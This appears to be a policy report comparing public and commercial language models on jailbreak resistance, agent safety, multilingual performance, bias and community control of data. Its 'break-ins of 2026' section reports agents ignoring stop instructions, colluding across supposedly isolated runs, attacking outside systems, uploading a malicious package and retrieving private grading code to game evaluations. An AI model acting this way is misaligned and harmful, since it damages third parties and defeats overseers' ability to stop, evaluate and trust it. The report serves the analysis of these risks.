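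Failure rates also varied widely within companies. DeepSeek's standard V3.2 failed in 9.6% of cases, less than a quarter of the rate for its Speciale version, which the company had tuned for long reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 33.1% of cases and its successor in 1.7%. Each company had the same owners and investors while its models' failure rates differed by a factor of more than four, so ownership can't be the main reason for the differences.

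Different tests also disagree about the same model. Llama 3.3 70B is a useful example because it appears in four of these studies.

| Study | What it tested | Llama 3.3 70B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Five kinds of jailbreak, six subjects | 4.3% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Jailbreaks with local details, many languages | 10.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Plain requests and human-written jailbreaks | 39.2% |
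| Mondal and colleagues | Persuasive requests about physical harm, four Indian languages | 46.8% |

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. Llama did worse than the smaller Apertus 1.5 in the Swiss team's own tests, but much better in the ETH Zurich jailbreak test. A ministry could therefore choose a benchmark to support the claim that its public model is safer than Meta's, or the opposite claim.

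*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models that might control a robot caring for patients. The median violation rate was 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. Companies make Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other open-weight models, so these figures don't compare public developers with private ones. A model's age also matters, and OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

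*SciHazard* (2026) helps explain the gap. On dangerous scientific questions, open models had an average harm score of 1.41 and closed ones 0.94, mostly because the closed models refused more requests (58% against 44%). When models did answer, the two groups' answers were nearly equally harmful. The second-worst of the 31 models was InternAgent, a scientific system from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which refused only 8% of requests. Its developers seem to have optimised it to help scientists and done little to prevent misuse. A public research institute could easily make that choice, since its users are mostly scientists who find refusals annoying.

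Together, the refusal tests suggest that commercial models resist jailbreaks somewhat better, at least when they come from companies that put serious work into safety. The tests don't show that being non-commercial causes the weakness. Non-commercial developers have fewer people to do this work, and the quick improvement of Apertus on translated requests suggests that a well-funded one might close the gap.

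### The break-ins of 2026

A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests without making it safe as an agent. Tong and colleagues also tested whether models would obey a human's instruction to stop partway through a long task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had failed in only 3.5% of jailbreak attempts, disobeyed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both tests, with failure rates of 0.3% and 2% respectively.

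The most serious known agent incidents of 2026 all involved commercial labs' models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

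Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company says it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

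Meta and Google had similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

No comparable incident involving a non-commercial developer's model is publicly known, but these developers have run very few of the tests in which one could happen. Even after 100 long agent tests without a break-in, the true break-in rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule.

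Commercial pressure may have contributed to the break-ins. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity in June and let the evaluation continue, and a company with close rivals has more reason to do that than a university. But any overworked engineer could make the mistake that connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and a small public team would have fewer colleagues to catch it. Such a team might also take longer to notice a break-in, since even OpenAI, with all its resources, took a week and noticed only after the victim disclosed it publicly.

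Capability was clearly necessary, because agents have to find a flaw in a well-defended system, write code that exploits it and keep working through many failed attempts. Current fully open models would probably fail at one of these steps. The first public developer to build an agent that can do all of this will face the same danger, whatever its reasons for building it. MBZUAI, with K2 Horizon, is perhaps the closest to doing so.

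### Weak safeguards and weak models

A model can have a poor safety score and still do little damage. The total harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and by the harm each success adds beyond what the person could have done without the model. The numbers below are invented, with 1,000 attempts in every case.

| Model | Attempts that succeed | Harm added per success | Total harm |
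|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, downloadable, refusals intact | 25% | 1 | 250 |
| Weak, downloadable, refusals removed | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Strong, hosted | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strong, downloadable, refusals removed | 100% | 100 | 100,000 |

Attacks succeed much more often against the weak model than against the strong hosted one, but the weak model does less harm as long as people leave its refusals in place. If people remove the refusals, the two models are equally harmful. The case in the last row is by far the worst, and better refusal training would not help prevent it.

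Low capability is the main barrier to serious misuse of current non-commercial models, as the Apertus team itself says. Better refusals are still useful because most people who misuse a model casually won't bother to alter it. Refusals also protect ordinary users, such as a teenager who asks about self-harm, and offices that give the model to their staff.

Low capability also creates dangers. Xu and colleagues gave the Apertus 1.5 models short factual questions about real subjects. The smaller model answered 71.5% of them falsely and only 15.2% correctly. The larger model answered 59.6% falsely, slightly worse than its predecessor. The questions come from a benchmark built to expose false answers, so the models should make fewer errors in everyday use. Still, a patient who relies on a weak model for medical information is more likely to be harmed by its mistakes than by anyone's malice.

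Apertus also shows that a developer can reduce some of these errors without making the model much more capable. When testers asked the smaller version about things that didn't exist, it answered that it didn't know 87% of the time, up from 27% for the first release. This kind of safety work helps ordinary users without helping criminals, so it suits a public developer particularly well.

The balance will change if public money makes these models stronger. If a developer improved its model tenfold but left its safeguards alone, the total in the first row would rise tenfold while the attack success rate stayed the same. Governments that pay for stronger public models should therefore not be reassured by a steady refusal score. They need to know what the model can do once its refusals are removed, and whether it stays within its limits when it works as an agent.

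## Whether they serve more languages and communities

Governments fund public and local models partly in the hope of serving people whom commercial labs neglect. Supporters call these models inclusive, by which they may mean that a model works well in small languages, that it treats groups of people fairly, or that communities have a say in how developers use their data. A model can write a small language well and still describe immigrants in stereotypes, or be fluent and fair even though nobody asked the speakers whose recordings went into it. Researchers have published plenty of evidence about performance in different languages, less about fairness, and very little about whether communities get a say.

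### National exams

Chae and colleagues attacked sovereign models' safeguards and also tested the models on knowledge of their home countries. For each of six languages, they collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school and civil service exams. For five of the languages, the table compares the main local model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama3-8B.

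| Language | Local model | Local model's score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 81.7% | 45.9% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 81.9% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | 87.6% | 37.9% |
| Thai | Typhoon (SCBX) | 45.8% | 72.7% | 47.1% |
| Norwegian | Nordic model (AI Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% | 62.4% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The Thai and Nordic results are the most disappointing, because SCBX and AI Sweden both started from Llama3-8B and their models did no better than it. Their scores were within three questions of Llama's, so the extra training seems to have added no measurable knowledge of Thailand or Norway.

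Chae and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate the models' answers to questions about local customs on a scale from 1 to 5, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai, compared with 1.0 for Llama3-8B. SCBX had apparently taught the model to write passable Thai but had taught it little about Thailand. The Nordic model scored 1.3 for fluency in Norwegian, compared with 2.6 for Llama, though it might have done better in Swedish.

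Only 15 people took part, an average of two or three per language, so small differences mean little. In Korean, for example, GPT-4o scored higher than Naver's model for cultural fit on questions about customs (4.8 against 4.3), but lower when both had to continue a passage from a Korean novel (4.3 against 4.7). GPT-4o's lead over the Nordic model, 5.0 against 1.8, is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

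A likely explanation is that facts carry over between languages much better than fluency does. A large model can learn about the Norwegian constitution from English text and needs only moderate Norwegian to answer an exam question about it. But it needs a lot of Thai text to write natural Thai. A local developer with a small budget therefore has a better chance of improving a model's fluency in the local language than of matching a big company on knowledge, even knowledge of the developer's own country.

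### Newer models

Those models all date from 2024. In the best recent comparison, Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 against current open-weight models from companies, though not against the leading closed ones. On SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions about Switzerland, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 77.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 74.3%. Apertus, the Swiss public model, scored 69.8%, even though it has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as either of the others.

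Apertus came closer to Gemma on Swiss questions, where it trailed by 8 points, than on MMLU, a general exam in English, where it trailed by 14. The Swiss team had put much of its effort into languages. Swissinfo reports that around 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for current AI models in general.

The smaller Apertus trails Qwen3.5 9B by an average of about six points on the 12 multilingual and cultural tests listed by Xu and colleagues, compared with the 13 points they report on English knowledge. The average is higher than the two or three points they give for the multilingual and cultural tests, which is the gap on a typical test, because Apertus does very badly on a few. It is 15 points behind on Global-MMLU, which covers general knowledge in many languages, but three or four points ahead on two of the tests, including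 one that measures how well models follow instructions in several languages.

### Romansh and Swahili

Local effort helped most with Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers and six written varieties. The first version of Apertus translated into Romansh better than comparable models but often strayed from the variety it was supposed to use. For version 1.5, the team took 5,000 Romansh texts in each variety, translated them into German with a translation system, and trained Apertus to translate the German back into the original Romansh. Apertus therefore learned to produce genuine Romansh, even though the German may contain machine errors. These 30,000 examples made up less than 1% of the data in that training stage.

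Bilingual annotators then scored translations from four models side by side, from 0 to 100, without knowing which model had produced which.

| Translation | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | EuroLLM 22B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Sursilvan (Romansh) | 51.8 | 77.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| English to Bernese German | 35.0 | 34.2 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| English to St. Gallen German | 25.0 | 28.3 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
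| English to Turkish | 77.7 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| English to Dutch | 72.5 | 73.8 | 85.0 | 71.3 |
| English to Hindi | 75.5 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 67.3 |

The annotators were members of the Swiss team and their professional contacts, who might have recognised Apertus's output or hoped it would win. That could shift a score by a few points, but hardly by 70. A bigger limitation is that the test included EuroLLM, from EU-funded universities and companies, and Ministral, from Mistral, but no leading commercial model.

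An automatic translation test compared Apertus 1.5 8B, the smaller Apertus model, with Gemma 4 31B, which is almost four times its size. The test used ChrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the characters in a translation match those in a human one. Apertus scored higher than Gemma in all six varieties of Romansh, including 62.2 to 45.5 in Sursilvan. But Gemma scored higher in Tanzanian Swahili, by 61.8 to 47.5, and Swahili has tens of millions of speakers.

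Apertus 1.0 had scored 53.2 in Swahili, so the update that helped Romansh speakers came with a loss for Swahili speakers. The smaller Apertus also lost at least five points in Tamil, Kannada, Urdu and Filipino. Its score in Serbian written in Cyrillic fell from 54.9 to 8.2, perhaps because it now answers in the Latin alphabet, which would sharply lower a score based on matching characters. A developer that advertises more than 1,000 languages can't give all of them the attention it gave Romansh, and without regular tests it may not notice when its model gets worse in one of them.

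Xu and colleagues also report that the smaller Apertus model beat closed commercial systems, Google Translate and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a collection of very hard translations in more than 100 languages. But it succeeded on only 12 of 911 texts (1.32%), and the larger Apertus succeeded on six. All the systems failed on almost every text, so the test can't establish much of a ranking.

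These results suggest that local effort helps most when a language is too small to interest a company and the developer has good text in that language. Thirty thousand Romansh examples made a large difference because other models had learned so little Romansh. The same number of Korean examples would probably help much less, since large companies already train on plenty of Korean. Even for Romansh, Apertus's lead may be temporary. The Swiss team has published its training examples, and Google could use them in the next Gemma, which would help Romansh speakers even though it would hurt Apertus's ranking.

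### Fairness between groups

*Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus, a public developer's model, reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. When the journalists prompted it, Apertus described an engineer as a 30-year-old man born in Zurich and a cleaner as a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman. A few prompts can reveal a stereotype, but they can't establish how often it appears or whether ChatGPT has it to the same degree.

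Researchers have found similar patterns. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), which presents a way to visualise bias across a model's possible answers, describes the first Apertus 70B playing a male character and talking about corporate leadership in words associated with intelligence and male stereotypes. The first version's technical report, by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, scored how well Apertus handled five kinds of harmful content in 12 languages, and fairness and justice was among its two worst in every language.

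The larger Apertus 1.5 nevertheless got the best score of seven models on BBQ, the bias test cited earlier. Many BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention a young man and an old man and ask which is bad with computers. The right answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

Training on many languages doesn't seem to explain that success. Before post-training, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 58.6% on BBQ, lower than Ai2's mostly English Olmo 3 32B at 61.8%. Its score then rose to 65.7% after the imitation stage, 68.1% after reinforcement learning and 80.5% after training on pairs of answers. In that last stage, an Alibaba model judged which answers were better, so a company's model contributed to a public developer's best fairness result. The extra caution from that stage helps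 on questions where the right answer is "can't tell", but it can't account for the whole score, because other BBQ questions contain the answer.

BBQ also covers mainly the prejudices that matter in the United States, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model treats Kosovans in Switzerland or Roma in Romania. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using 12,000 Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French and German instead of translating American questions. Gender bias was strongest in Spanish, while racial and religious bias were strongest in German. Bias also differed between countries with the same language, and was higher for Mexico than for Spain.

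In Sun's study, three proprietary models were consistently less biased than three open-weight ones. This counts against the idea that publishing weights makes a model fairer, but it doesn't show that companies' models are fairer than public ones.

Training for a region doesn't reliably remove stereotypes either. *Gendered by Design*, from GENDER.ED at the University of Edinburgh, describes tests of EuroLLM, a model made for European languages, for 16 gender stereotypes in 30 languages. The model associated women most strongly with beauty and men with toughness. Among the models tested, larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones, so a public developer can't assume a bigger budget will solve the problem.

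*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) included several models that developers had adapted to local languages. When researchers asked directly about gender roles, the models reflected the patterns of the country concerned, but they favoured men when they generated media in that country's language. A developer who tests a model only with direct questions could therefore miss the bias that readers will encounter. Testing is also hard in some languages, and native speakers' Yoruba translation of one test item confused a cook with a police officer.

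None of these studies shows that non-commercial developers make fairer models, but published training data makes the source of a bias easier to trace.

### Who decides how data is used

A model can serve a community's language without giving the community any power over the model. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, wanted to serve the language and give the community that power. In 2018 it ran a campaign asking people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition, which helps it transcribe its archive of older native speakers.

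The licence for this data is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. Anyone who wants to use them has to ask, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori. A company that wanted to train a commercial voice assistant on them would have to negotiate with Te Hiku, which could refuse. Individual speakers don't vote on each request, so their influence depends on how well Te Hiku represents them.

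The licence binds only people who accept it. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, some of it in Māori, and Te Hiku's team objected that the company had not asked the people concerned. A community can restrict access to its own archive, but much of its language may already be on public websites.

Masakhane, a network of volunteer researchers across Africa that began in 2019, lets participants choose which languages and tasks to work on. People without formal training in AI can collect texts, judge translations and become co-authors. By 2020 the network had built translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human ratings for about a third of them. Masakhane publishes most of what it makes, so a Nigerian student can build on it freely, but companies such as Google can also use it without owing the contributors anything.

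Lawyers at the University of Pretoria have proposed a compromise, the Nwulite Obodo licence. Under it, people in developing countries can use African data on easy terms, while users in richer countries must give something back. This seems fairer than treating a student and a large company alike, but small language groups will struggle to enforce it against a company that doesn't disclose its training data.

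The Swiss approach gives communities less formal power. Website owners can opt out, but Romansh speakers have no body like Te Hiku to set terms for using the published Romansh data. If they objected, the Swiss team couldn't recall it. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the team agreed in September 2026 to receive feedback that people volunteer through Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton. Users can report bad answers this way, but the developers decide what to do about them.

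Community control partly conflicts with full openness. For a language with a large public literature, openness probably does more good than community control. For recordings of elders, or of a language that outsiders once suppressed, the speakers have a strong claim to decide for themselves.

### Whether anyone uses the models

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people it reaches. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its community work, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative models. There could be more, because the team can't see every copy that people run.

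Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026) compares two versions of ZüriCityGPT, the digital agency's assistant for questions about the city of Zurich. The main version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had more than 39,000 conversations, and a separate version that used Apertus had 3,400. By Liip's automatic scoring of similar questions, both gave acceptable answers about equally often, but 72% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were good, compared with 55% of Apertus's. Apertus also declined to answer when someone asked in French whether it spoke French, although its makers promote it for the languages it supports.

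Liip later updated both versions. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers to real users in July and August 2026 were good, compared with 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison is rough because visitors chose which version to use and asked different questions. But public training data gives a resident who wants to know when to put out the recycling little reason to choose the weaker assistant. In September, Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus for a client.

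Apertus does better where an institution has a particular need. The canton of Ticino is switching to a version of the small Apertus model, adapted by the local firm Artificialy, to translate its administrative documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* says Artificialy trained it on Romanian and Ukrainian as well as Switzerland's official languages, then refined it with manually translated examples and human feedback. The cantonal migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages and must keep them confidential. SwissCommunity, a website for Swiss people abroad, mentions a school in Nigeria that uses Apertus to develop lessons in a language largely absent from other models.

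A model that few people choose for themselves can still serve people if an office or school uses it on their behalf. A Ukrainian refugee whose documents the migration office translates with Apertus may never have heard of the model and won't appear in its download figures. But someone has to adapt the model and pay to run it, which the original developer's budget usually doesn't cover. Supporters of public models would have a stronger case if they published how many people such services reach, in which languages, and how often the translations are wrong.
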